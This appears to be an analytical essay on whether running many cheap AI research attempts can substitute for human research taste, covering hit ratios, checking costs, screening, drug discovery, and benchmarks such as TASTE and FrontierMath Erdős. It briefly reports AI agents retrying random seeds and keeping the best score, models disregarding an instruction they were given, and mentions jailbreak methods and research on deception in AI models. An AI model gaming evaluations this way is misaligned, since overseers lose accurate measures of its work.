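The evidence on raising output deliberately is mixed. Students who had more ideas because their timetable changed had proportionally more moderately good ones, while Australian universities that were paid per paper published more papers of lower relative quality. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011) describes a study by Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan of how incentives affected submissions to *Science* and publications in it between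 2000 and 2009. Cash bonuses for authors, which were common in China, Korea and Turkey, increased submissions but had no effect on success in getting published.

The average hit ratio is a poor guide to the value of extra work when the additional papers are less likely to be hits. Suppose a laboratory publishes 20 papers a year with a hit ratio of 5%, which gives it an average of one hit a year. If it doubles its output to 40 papers and the additional ones have a hit ratio of only 1%, it will average 1.2 hits a year. Its overall ratio is still 3%, but each additional hit takes an average of 100 extra papers.

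AI systems avoid one cause of this decline. A scientist who writes twice as many papers has half as much time for each, whereas a company can run twice as many copies of a model and give each copy as much computing time as before. In this respect the premise is more likely to hold for AI than for people, but it is less likely to hold in another, because copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas.

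### Whether the AI hit ratio is above zero and constant

An AI system's hit ratio can't be inferred from human careers. The best evidence that repeated attempts can help comes from problems with known answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, with many attempts at each. At least one answer was correct for 82.9% of the problems after 100 attempts per problem, and for 98.44% after 10,000.

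These figures also show that the chance of success varied widely between problems. If every problem had been equally hard, a success rate of 82.9% after 100 attempts would imply a chance of about 1.75% per attempt, and 300 attempts would have solved more than 99% of the problems. But 1.56% remained unsolved after 10,000 attempts, so the model's chance on those problems must have been tiny or zero. Stronger models can solve more problems, but a research programme may still depend on one question for which the system never produces the right idea, and more attempts at other questions would not help.

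How much this matters depends on what kind of progress is wanted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that revolutionary ideas in AI come years apart and that most progress is incremental: researchers enlarge a system, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this view, "large-scale research progress is mostly a function of tools and resources", because these determine how many experiments people can run and how fast. Anthropic's staff have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the description fits much engineering research. Small improvements are common enough that the hit ratio is well above zero, but past incremental successes would be weak evidence that the ratio for new theories is above zero at all.

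Anthropic's nine agents do not cleanly test the premise, because they learned as they went. They shared findings, read the records of failed training runs and ran tests that needed few resources before more demanding ones. Wen and colleagues describe an idea that scores badly because of a technical fault in training. A simple trial-and-error search might abandon the whole approach, while an agent that reads the records can fix the fault and try again. This learning should make later attempts better than earlier ones, so the hit ratio would rise. The agents' success therefore supports combining volume with feedback, rather than a constant chance of success per attempt.

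*Takes on automating alignment*, an online essay, attributes more of the result to volume. According to the essay, people could have outperformed the agents if they had run as many experiments. If so, the agents' advantage came from the number of experiments rather than better ideas. Testing this would require human researchers to run the same number of experiments, which would take them much longer.

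### What a hit costs

Even if the hit ratio is constant, volume is useful only if hits are affordable. Someone has to pay for every attempt and, without a way of discarding failures early, for checking every attempt too. Checking cost is what it costs to establish whether a finished piece of research is correct and worth having. If the hit ratio is h, one hit takes 1/h attempts on average. The average cost of a hit is therefore:

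cost per hit = (cost of attempt + checking cost) / hit ratio

Suppose, using invented figures, that a human research project costs $100,000 to run and $2,000 to check, and has a 5% chance of being a hit. Each hit then costs an average of $102,000 / 0.05, or $2.04 million. If an AI attempt costs $100 to run and the same $2,000 to check, but has a 0.1% chance of being a hit, each hit costs an average of $2,100 / 0.001, or $2.1 million. The AI hits cost slightly more even though each attempt is a thousand times cheaper to run.

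Checking accounts for 95% of the AI total. Making the attempts free would lower the cost of an AI hit only to $2 million, while halving the cost of each check would lower it to $1.1 million. If each check cost $20, an AI hit would cost $120,000, while a human one would still cost about $2 million.

The $100 in this example is a plausible price for a modest attempt. Anthropic's experiment cost about $18,000 for 800 hours of work, or $22 an hour for each agent, so $100 would buy between four and five hours. The example leaves out the time people spend setting up the work.

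A cheap screen, meaning a fallible judgment that decides which attempts get a full check, can also reduce the cost per hit. Suppose a $1 screen passes 80% of hits and 5% of everything else. From 100,000 AI attempts that include 100 hits, it passes 80 hits and 4,995 failures, so 5,075 attempts go on to the $2,000 check. The attempts cost $10 million, the screen $100,000 and the checks $10.15 million. The total is $20.25 million, or about $253,000 for each of the 80 hits.

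| Method | Cost of attempt | Full check | Share of attempts checked | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human project, 5% hit ratio | $100,000 | $2,000 | 100% | $2.04 million |
| AI attempt, 0.1% hit ratio | $100 | $2,000 | 100% | $2.1 million |
| AI attempt, cheap check | $100 | $20 | 100% | $120,000 |
| AI attempt, $1 screen first | $100 | $2,000 | 5.1% | $253,000 |

The screen saves money because it is accurate. A screen that passed a random 5% of attempts would find only five of the 100 hits, at a cost of about $4 million each, which is worse than checking everything. Volume has replaced some human judgment in this example, but only because the screen, which is also a form of judgment, is cheap and fairly accurate.

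Judging ideas before anyone works on them can save even more. If the same $1 screen could judge proposals as accurately as finished work, and proposals cost almost nothing, only 5.1% of them would need the $100 attempt and the $2,000 check. The cost per hit would fall to about $134,000. Even if the screen let through 9.5% of failures instead of 5%, the cost would only rise to that of screening finished work. Research taste would be valuable to an AI system at this stage, although *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) classes evaluating research ideas among the tasks that are hard to verify.

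Good judgment is proportionally as valuable when attempts are cheap as when they are expensive. The cost of a hit is the cost of an attempt divided by the hit ratio, so raising the ratio tenfold cuts the cost of a hit to a tenth, whether an attempt costs $100 or $100,000. A laboratory with expensive attempts saves more dollars per hit, but any organisation with a fixed budget would get ten times as many hits.

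The formula assumes that anyone who can pay for more checks can get them, but the experts or laboratories needed are often unavailable. *When AI builds itself* warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. When checks are scarce, the hit ratio among the attempts that get checked matters more than the price of an attempt. Suppose a field can carry out only 1,000 full checks a year. Unscreened AI attempts with a 0.1% ratio would yield one hit a year, however many attempts the system produced. With the $1 screen, they would yield about 16 hits for roughly $4 million. Human projects with a 5% ratio would yield 50 hits, though at a cost of $102 million.

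### When the check makes mistakes

The cost figures also depend on the full check always being right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines what happens when a language model keeps trying until an answer passes a fallible test. For instance, a set of software tests may miss a bug and let an incorrect program pass. More attempts raise the chance that an answer passes, but they don't make the test more accurate.

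If the test passes a share s of hits and a share f of failures, and the hit ratio is h, the chance that an accepted result is a real hit is:

hs / (hs + (1 − h)f)

Suppose a check passes every hit and mistakenly passes 1% of failures. If 5% of human projects are hits, 84% of the accepted results will be real hits. If 0.1% of AI attempts are hits, only 9% will be, or about one true result for every ten false ones. Making more attempts would not change these percentages, because it would add true and false results in the same proportion.

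Volume can also be wasted if a system cannot tell which of its results is right. *Large Language Monkeys* tested two common ways of choosing a final answer to math problems. One took the most frequent answer, and the other used a reward model, which is trained to score answers. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the method that improved more went from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy. Nearly every problem had a correct answer among the 10,000 attempts, but these methods seldom found it when most of the other answers were wrong.

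Repeated testing creates a further problem when scores depend partly on luck. If someone tests a useless method 100 times, its best score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above its true value, which in a single test would look like strong evidence of success. The agents in Anthropic's experiment could submit results without limit, and some tried many random starting values for the same method and kept whichever scored best. A final test on data the agents could never practice on can remove the advantage from luck, though it adds to the checking work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that the best methods its agents found for reducing problems such as deception in AI models also worked on a benchmark that the researchers had held back.

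### The experience of drug discovery

Drug companies greatly increased the number of compounds they made and tested long before AI systems began to propose research. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites an estimate that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s. Automated screening then made testing collections of compounds against a biological target about ten times cheaper. But the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

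Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to show how this could happen. Each candidate drug has a true value, which becomes known only after expensive trials, and a score from an earlier, cheaper test. The correlation between the two measures how well the test predicts success. When good candidates are rare, raising this correlation by 0.1, for example from 0.4 to 0.5, often increases the share of selected candidates that succeed more than testing ten times as many candidates does. If the correlation is very low, even testing thousands of times as many hardly changes that share.

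Adding more tests is an imperfect remedy. In one version of the model, the best tenth of candidates count as successes. With a single test that correlates at 0.9 with the truth, a company has to screen 14 candidates for each success it finds. With two tests that correlate at 0.7 with the truth and with each other, it has to screen 33, and with three at 0.6 it has to screen 70. A second test can even make selection worse if it correlates strongly with the first but only weakly with the truth. A panel of AI judges that make the same mistakes could have this problem.

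Scannell and Bosley hypothesize, but don't prove, that bad tests caused the rise in drug costs. They suggest that the tests that predicted best led to good treatments, so companies had less reason to keep working on those diseases and turned to ones with poorer tests. Existing drugs also make it harder for a new one to be worth having. The history still shows that an enormous increase in cheap attempts need not produce more successes, even when a whole industry has strong reasons to succeed.

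The industry continued to screen large numbers of compounds. According to *Badapple*, specialists came to agree that testing more compounds was not enough and that experts also had to choose which ones to include. Researchers now use computers to evaluate millions of compounds before any laboratory work. *Beyond the Score* describes the main difficulty as choosing which few to test in the laboratory, where time and money are limited.

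### When only the best result counts

So far, every hit has counted equally. But sometimes only the best result matters, such as the fastest program or the most effective drug. In such cases, as with brainstormed ideas, the benefit of more attempts depends on how widely their quality varies.

If quality follows a bell curve, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the expected best of n attempts, in standard deviations above the mean:

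(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

It holds for up to 100 million attempts. The double logarithm makes the result grow extremely slowly.

The outcome is very different when quality is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large values make up much of the total. In a simple example, the lowest possible value is 1 and the chance that an attempt exceeds x is 1/x². The average value is then 2, and the expected best of n attempts is about 1.77√n, or 0.89√n times the average.

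| Attempts | Best under a bell curve (standard deviations above the mean) | Best under the heavy-tailed distribution (multiples of the average) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 89 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 886 |

Under the bell curve, going from 10,000 attempts to a million raises the average best result by only one standard deviation. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, the same increase makes the average best result ten times as valuable. Rare, enormous values raise the heavy-tailed averages, so the median best result is about a third lower than the average.

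These distributions also show how many poor attempts it takes to match a few good ones. Suppose the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, and human attempts are on average two standard deviations better than AI attempts and equally variable. An AI system would then need about 3,000 attempts to match the expected best of ten human ones, or about 200,000 if the human advantage were three standard deviations. In the heavy-tailed example, if each human attempt were worth ten times as much as an AI attempt, the AI system would need 100 times as many attempts, or 1,000 to match ten.

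Research probably has a heavier tail than the bell curve, since a few papers receive a large share of all citations. Simonton's proposed measure of creativity also has a long, thin upper tail, but it cannot exceed 1. After a few thousand attempts, the best idea would probably be close to that maximum, and further attempts could improve on it only slightly. Higher volume keeps producing large gains only if the value of results has no such ceiling, as might be true of their practical or economic effects.

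All these figures depend on someone being able to identify the best result. If quality and a judge's scores both follow bell curves, the expected quality of the judge's first choice, in standard deviations above the mean, is the expected best multiplied by the correlation between the scores and true quality. With 1,000 attempts and a correlation of 0.3, the judge's choice will average 0.97 standard deviations above the mean. A better judge, with a correlation of 0.7, will average 1.08 with only ten attempts.

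### How repetition limits volume

The calculations also assume that every attempt is new. A system that has the same idea twice has paid for two attempts and gained one idea. Suppose it draws at random from K equally likely ideas. The chance of missing a particular idea in one draw is 1 − 1/K, and the chance of missing it in all of n draws is (1 − 1/K)^n. The expected number of different ideas is therefore:

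K(1 − (1 − 1/K)^n)

If K is 1,000, the first 100 draws yield about 95 different ideas, so repetition hardly matters. The first 1,000 draws yield 632, and the next 1,000 add only 232. By 10,000 draws, the system has almost certainly produced every idea it can, and further draws are useless even at a cent each.

Repetition also undermines the assumption of a constant hit ratio. A discovery counts only once, so after n draws the chance that the next draw is a new hit is the original hit ratio multiplied by (1 − 1/K)^n. In the example, this chance falls to 37% of its original value after 1,000 draws and to 14% after 2,000. The system still generates ideas as well as it did at the start, but most of them are now repeats.

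Real systems produce some ideas more often than others, which increases repetition. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 ideas account for 90% of the draws. Then 1,000 draws will yield only about 195 different ideas, instead of the 632 expected if all ideas were equally likely. The system will have found nearly all the common ideas but only about a tenth of the rare ones. If the best ideas are unusual, as Simonton's definition of creativity implies, high volume will mostly produce repeats of less valuable ones.

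Wen and colleagues saw this tendency in their experiment, where they sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods and measured how evenly the work was spread among them. Agents with no assigned directions soon concentrated on a few families. When each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting point, their ideas stayed more diverse and they made faster progress. In development tests, asking Claude for a large pool of specific ideas in advance also produced too many of the same kind. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced the problem but did not remove it.

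It is easy to give nine agents different directions, so repetition need not be a serious obstacle at that scale. For a million attempts, a person or a system would have to supply many more useful directions. The formula also assumes a fixed pool of ideas, but new experimental results may add to that pool, in which case K will grow during the search.

### When volume wins and when it loses

Putting the cost formula for people beside the one for AI gives a test of whether volume is the cheaper way to obtain hits of equal value. AI attempts win when:

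AI hit ratio / human hit ratio > (AI attempt + checking cost) / (human attempt + checking cost)

In the example with the $2,000 check, the AI system's hit ratio is 2% of the human one, but an AI attempt costs 2.06% as much as a human attempt, including the check, so each AI hit costs slightly more. With a $20 check, an AI attempt costs only 0.12% as much, and AI hits are far cheaper. With a $50,000 check, it costs 33% as much, and the AI system would need a hit ratio of about 1.7%, 17 times its actual ratio, to break even. As checks become more expensive, the low price of AI attempts matters less, and the comparison comes to depend almost entirely on the hit ratios.

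Volume is therefore most likely to succeed where a computer can check results quickly and accurately, the system can produce many different ideas, and one excellent result makes up for many failures. Making a program run faster is a good example, as long as tests can also confirm that it still works correctly. A clinical trial is the opposite, because it may cost more than the research that suggested the drug, and failures can harm patients.

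How hard it is to check research varies even within one field. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith divides AI safety research into empirical and conceptual work. He thinks people can evaluate experiments fairly well because science has a good record of doing so, although this is harder than reading off a score. People check conceptual arguments mainly by thinking about them, which he considers a much weaker check. An AI system could write thousands of such arguments in a day, but experts would have to read them and might disagree about which were right.

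Between these extremes, volume still needs human judgment. People can choose a problem worth solving, assign different directions and design a test that is hard to cheat, then leave the AI system to make the attempts. Anthropic divided the work in roughly this way in its experiment. Its researchers chose a problem with a single numerical score, which Anthropic acknowledges made it unusually suitable for automation. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in such research to shift from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Researchers designing an evaluation have to decide what counts as a hit before the agents begin, and a poor choice can direct thousands of attempts at the wrong goal.

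## How well people and AI models pick promising research in advance

Even with a good evaluation, someone has to decide which ideas to try. In the earlier cost example, a $1 screen passed 80% of hits and 5% of failures. If its scores for hits and for failures both followed bell curves of the same width, it would rank a hit above a failure in 96% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In many tests of research taste, judges also pick the better of two ideas, so we can roughly compare their results with that 96%, and real judges score well below it.

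### Agreement and accuracy in peer review

Scientists mostly select research through peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper or grant application. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has tested how consistent peer review is by having two committees judge the same papers. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) cites 75.8% agreement on the conference's 2021 decisions.

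Committees agree on many papers partly because they reject most of them. Suppose two committees each accept a quarter of submissions. If both chose at random, they would still agree on 62.5% of papers. With 75.8% agreement, 12.1% of all submissions would get in with the first committee but not the second, so nearly half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

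Reviewers can also agree without being accurate, since two committees may like the same fashionable topics. Researchers can measure accuracy by comparing reviewers' scores with the citations the work later received. But they usually have results only for funded grants or accepted papers, which makes reviewers look less accurate than they are. Suppose scores correlate at 0.5 with the eventual quality of all proposals, and a funder supports the top fifth. Among the funded projects alone, the correlation would be only about 0.26, because those projects' scores differ much less. Reviewers who reliably reject hopeless proposals but can't rank the good ones are still useful, but data on funded projects would hide most of their skill.

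Adding the rejected proposals doesn't fully solve the problem. A rejected project may have few citations simply because it wasn't funded, which would make the reviewers' judgments look more accurate than they were. Reviewers of finished papers also have an advantage over anyone choosing what to work on, because they can see the results.

### Predicting which method will work

Wen and colleagues tested judgment without that advantage. They took pairs of competing methods from AI papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules, and removed the results from the descriptions. The task was to say which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests.

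To judge 45 pairs about language models, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers and divided them into groups of five by topic. Each person spent about nine minutes on a pair, and the majority's choice became the group's answer. The groups were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The best researchers on each topic were right 60.0% of the time combined, but Wen and colleagues chose them by their scores on the same 45 pairs, so some were probably lucky.

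Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the NeurIPS figure. But each expert's own vote counts toward that majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time, so these experts' judgments had little in common.

An AI system did better on the same pairs, choosing correctly in 29 (64.4%) against the experts' 22. It combined a search tool for older papers with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that Wen and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further) on 6,000 earlier comparisons. A difference of seven pairs is weak evidence, but the system also chose correctly in 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs. At least one method in every pair had appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorized the results.

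Without fine-tuning, the leading models of the time scored close to 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. But each model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got no credit if it changed its answer. A model that guessed afresh each time would have scored about 25%, so a score near 50% may reflect some skill.

Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished ideas, half from an AI system and half from human experts. Researchers had spent an average of 103.4 hours carrying out each idea. The system predicted whether each idea would beat the existing method, and it was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). This result matters most for screening AI-generated research, but it is also the least certain. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

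*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports 77.1% accuracy for a much smaller fine-tuned model and 61.1% for GPT-5. Its pairs came from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. The result is weaker evidence of foresight because the training and test ideas came from the same years. Methods on a leaderboard may also come from different papers and differ in ways that have little to do with the idea. Wen and colleagues avoided this second problem by comparing only methods from the same paper.

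A judge with 77% accuracy would still save money. In the bell-curve model, keeping 80% of hits would mean letting through 42% of failures, compared with 5% for the better screen. Each hit in the cost example would then cost about $1.2 million, compared with $253,000 with the better screen and $2.1 million with no screen. At 60% accuracy, each hit would cost about $1.8 million.

Prediction can also help an AI agent in the middle of a project. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of taste in choosing experiments, treats prediction as a way to save computing, because an agent that can foresee a result doesn't need to run the experiment. No forecaster can predict scores perfectly, since two correct programs written from the same description can produce slightly different ones.

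### Judging proposals that nobody has carried out

A benchmark score reveals little about whether a problem was worth solving, so researchers usually have to rely on one another's opinions. In August 2026 Baig and colleagues published TASTE, a benchmark that tests whether AI models share experienced researchers' preferences among proposals for AI safety research. The work came from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, and two of its three authors work for the company.

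Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals by human researchers. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have led to these proposals, and added some questions of their own. Opus 4.6 then wrote three proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in total. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

Four researchers first judged each question's proposals alone. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair.

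| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise that agreement rose from 53% for all judgments before discussion to 68% for confident judgments after it, though the 68% is based on only about 60 comparisons. Discussion alone did not produce that rise, since overall agreement was slightly lower afterwards. Only confident researchers agreed with the other pair clearly more often than chance, so in most cases one researcher's preference barely predicted another's.

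Their recorded discussions help explain why. In 23% of 129 disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the project. But in 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, which more careful reading could fix.

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs, and the researcher's preference counted as the correct answer for each.

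Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would give the right answer 77% of the time. For many pairs of proposals, no single outside researcher had scored both, so they compared scores that could come from two different people. Agreement was 83% in the 50 of 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures apply only to clear cases. One researcher supplied about 40% of the right answers, so a model could lose many points by disagreeing with that person.

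The 19 AI models scored from 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 60% (Anthropic's Fable 5), with an average of 52%. The 60% is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on other kinds of task but scored 51% and 48%, so general ability had not been enough to produce good research taste.

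Other results suggest that Fable 5 was not just lucky. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the 18 pairs that answered the same question, it scored only 31% when it could see the question. The researchers had told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models did so anyway. Hiding the question raised five models' average score on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore be fairly easy to close.

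Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. The models preferred proposals they judged more important, and these judgements matched the researchers' preferences only weakly. The models seem to have had useful information about novelty that they did not use when choosing, much like the Amsterdam students who could recognise original ideas but didn't choose them.

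Models may also approve too many proposals to work as a screen. *rTaste* (2026), another test of research agents' judgment, cites evidence that models are strongly biased toward approval when asked whether a proposal is sound.

TASTE does not fully establish that people judge research better than models. Unlike the models, the researchers could discuss the proposals with a colleague. More importantly, the answers scored as correct are preferences. Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so nobody knows which would have led to useful research. The ten researchers came from two organisations in the same field and may have shared mistaken ideas about what works. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the experts' majority verdict was wrong slightly more than half the time.

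Baig and colleagues also ran a small trial in December 2025. They had an AI system write 40 proposals, picked the best two and entered them in the first round of selection for the fellowship programme without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Two proposals are too few to judge the system, but by choosing from a larger pool, people did find one that ranked about average.

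### Using later research as the answer

Researchers can check predictions against what the field does next instead of relying on opinion. Baig and colleagues cite TastyBench, which measures taste by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. It ranked 38 papers on training language models to reason. Several leading models from late 2025 compared the papers, but none predicted the ranking well. But every paper had at least 20 citations, so the test left out the failures, just as studies of funded grants do. Citations can also come quickly because a topic is fashionable or the authors are famous.

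In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level in matching the papers researchers cited and 18% in matching their ideas. The models could find the topics and methods a field would take up, but rarely the specific approaches its researchers pursued.

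This is good evidence that models don't yet generate ideas like a research community, but matching what researchers pursued doesn't make an idea valuable. The comparison would penalise a model for a valuable idea that nobody else had in 2026 and reward it for a dull project that many people pursued. Perfect agreement with people would be the wrong goal if AI research is meant to find what they would miss.

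Vague ideas are also easier to match. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, let each system submit up to five ideas about what a field would study next, in 624 tests across 52 topics. Qwen2.5, a family of small models, scored higher than GPT-4.1, while the newer Qwen3.5 scored lower. Qwen2.5 made broader forecasts, and Li and colleagues could not tell how much of its lead came from that. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) avoids the problem by describing models' preferences instead of ranking the models. It records which of two plausible directions each model chooses for a project.

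### Choosing the next step in a project

Taste also matters in smaller decisions, such as what to try after an experiment fails. Anthropic examined 129 sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem and at some point gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better next step.

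Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison favors the models, because it picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

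If both the 64% and the 20% applied to the same model, researchers would have to go astray in over two-thirds of their decisions for the model's suggestion to be better more than half the time. That seems unlikely for experienced people. The test is also limited because nobody followed the models' suggestions to see where they led, and because the judge came from the same family as the models and may have made the same errors.

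The results make a stronger case for using a model as a second opinion. Researchers heading in the wrong direction usually don't know it, and in those cases a model often proposed a better idea. This helps only if the researcher can recognise the better of two suggestions, which Anthropic did not test.

### What good taste might be worth

Even a modest advantage in taste could matter a lot if it applied to every experiment in a laboratory. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, includes this effect in its model of how fast AI could improve. The group assumes that the taste of a researcher three standard deviations above the median is 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's. If that advantage came entirely from a higher hit ratio, and the median researcher had one hit in 30 attempts, the top researcher would have about one in eight.

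The model extends this relationship beyond the human range. Taste grows by about 55% with each standard deviation, so an AI system nine standard deviations above the human median would have taste worth about 50 times the median. A limit built into the model makes the projected increase smaller. Even among humans, the evidence for steady percentage growth is thin, since it comes from a survey of 12 people.

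Critics also question whether the model should average the taste of everyone in a laboratory. With an average, the best three people in a laboratory of 1,000 would contribute only about 1% of the total, but senior researchers often choose directions for everybody else. If those three chose all the projects, the laboratory's taste could be close to 3.7 times the median instead of about 1.1 times. The modellers accept that the average is a simplification and had meant to replace it. They also don't model how people and AI systems might make up for each other's weaknesses.

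A laboratory can gain this much only if it knows who its best judges are, and a short record of hits does not reliably identify them. Giving a few people control over every project would also reduce the variety of ideas, which would harm the laboratory's research if their confident judgments were wrong.

### Where people still choose better

Whether people or models pick better depends on the kind of choice. The evidence suggests that fine-tuned models are better than experts at predicting which of two methods will score higher on a benchmark. But those experts had only about nine minutes per pair, and they might do much better on their own projects, where they have months of experience with what fails.

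People seem to be better than AI models at judging whether a proposal is worthwhile when no score can settle the question, but the evidence comes from cases where a researcher was strongly confident and saw a large difference in quality. During a project, people also often make good decisions that current models can't improve on. Anthropic goes further and says people are still better at choosing which problems matter. This is plausible, but it is based on the company's experience rather than on a comparison of finished projects that people and models had chosen.

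This suggests that a laboratory with cheap experiments should save human judgment for choices people feel sure about. Researchers with only medium confidence agreed with their colleagues less than half the time, even after discussing the proposals. In such cases, running both projects may be better than arguing further about which is more promising.

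## What AI systems that produce research in volume have yielded

Running two projects instead of arguing about which is better helps only if one of them succeeds and somebody can tell that it has. The clearest figures on how often this happens come from mathematics, because computers can check a proof written in a suitable form. The largest public release of AI-produced research so far was also in mathematics, with hundreds of manuscripts released on a single day in October 2026.

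### Sixty-eight open problems at a fixed price

The prolific mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems for others to solve. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website, which listed 1,217 in September 2026, 652 of them unsolved. They vary enormously in difficulty, and many that AI systems had already solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 open problems that Bloom thought especially interesting and difficult. A person's solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal, so Bloom had set the threshold for a hit before any system in the test made an attempt.

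Each system had to prove or disprove a statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A separate program then checked that the system had proved exactly the statement it was given, without redefining the terms or assuming the answer. The research organisation Epoch AI expects this check to accept a false proof only very rarely, according to its own account of the test, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

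Five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At $300 per attempt and a hit ratio of 3%, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for an important open problem. However, two successes are too few for a precise estimate, and the true ratio could plausibly be from 0.4% to 10%.

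The actual cost was higher because the test metered spending at a cheaper model's rates, as OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra. Failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by leaving out a third solution, which had cost $405. If all three solutions and the actual spending are counted, each solution cost about $12,000.

Lean makes checking easy partly by making each attempt more work. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, its written proof was 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Most of that code re-derived a known result that the written proof could cite but the Lean library lacked. A system might therefore find a correct argument for one of the 68 problems but run out of money before finishing the formal version, which would make its hit ratio look lower than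 it is.

Two earlier benchmarks of open problems require an object that a computer can test, such as a graph with certain properties, instead of a formal proof. If no such object exists, every attempt fails, however good the system. Epoch AI, which also made one of these benchmarks, estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable for this reason. It removed two problems in July 2026 because the checking programs could not reliably identify a correct solution. In the Erdős test, a system can succeed by proving that a conjecture is false, so false conjectures do not lower the hit ratio in the same way.

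### What further attempts added

Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts at the same problems with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to its setup. These runs were not systematic, but they give some idea of what happens when one system retries the same problems. The table includes the first run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
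| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Seven more problems, with at most one completed attempt each, also went unsolved. In all, about 200 attempts yielded 14 valid proofs, a success rate of 7%, but those proofs solved only five problems. If every attempt had had a 7% chance of success, whatever the problem, three attempts at each would have solved about 13 of the 68. As with the mathematics exercises in *Large Language Monkeys*, the chance of success varied so much between problems that repeated attempts mostly solved the easy ones again.

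All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved. The first run found three of the five solutions, including the one that went over budget. The later attempts added only two, at roughly $90,000 to $100,000 each. Some of that money went on problems the system had already solved, so stopping work on each problem after its first success would have cost less.

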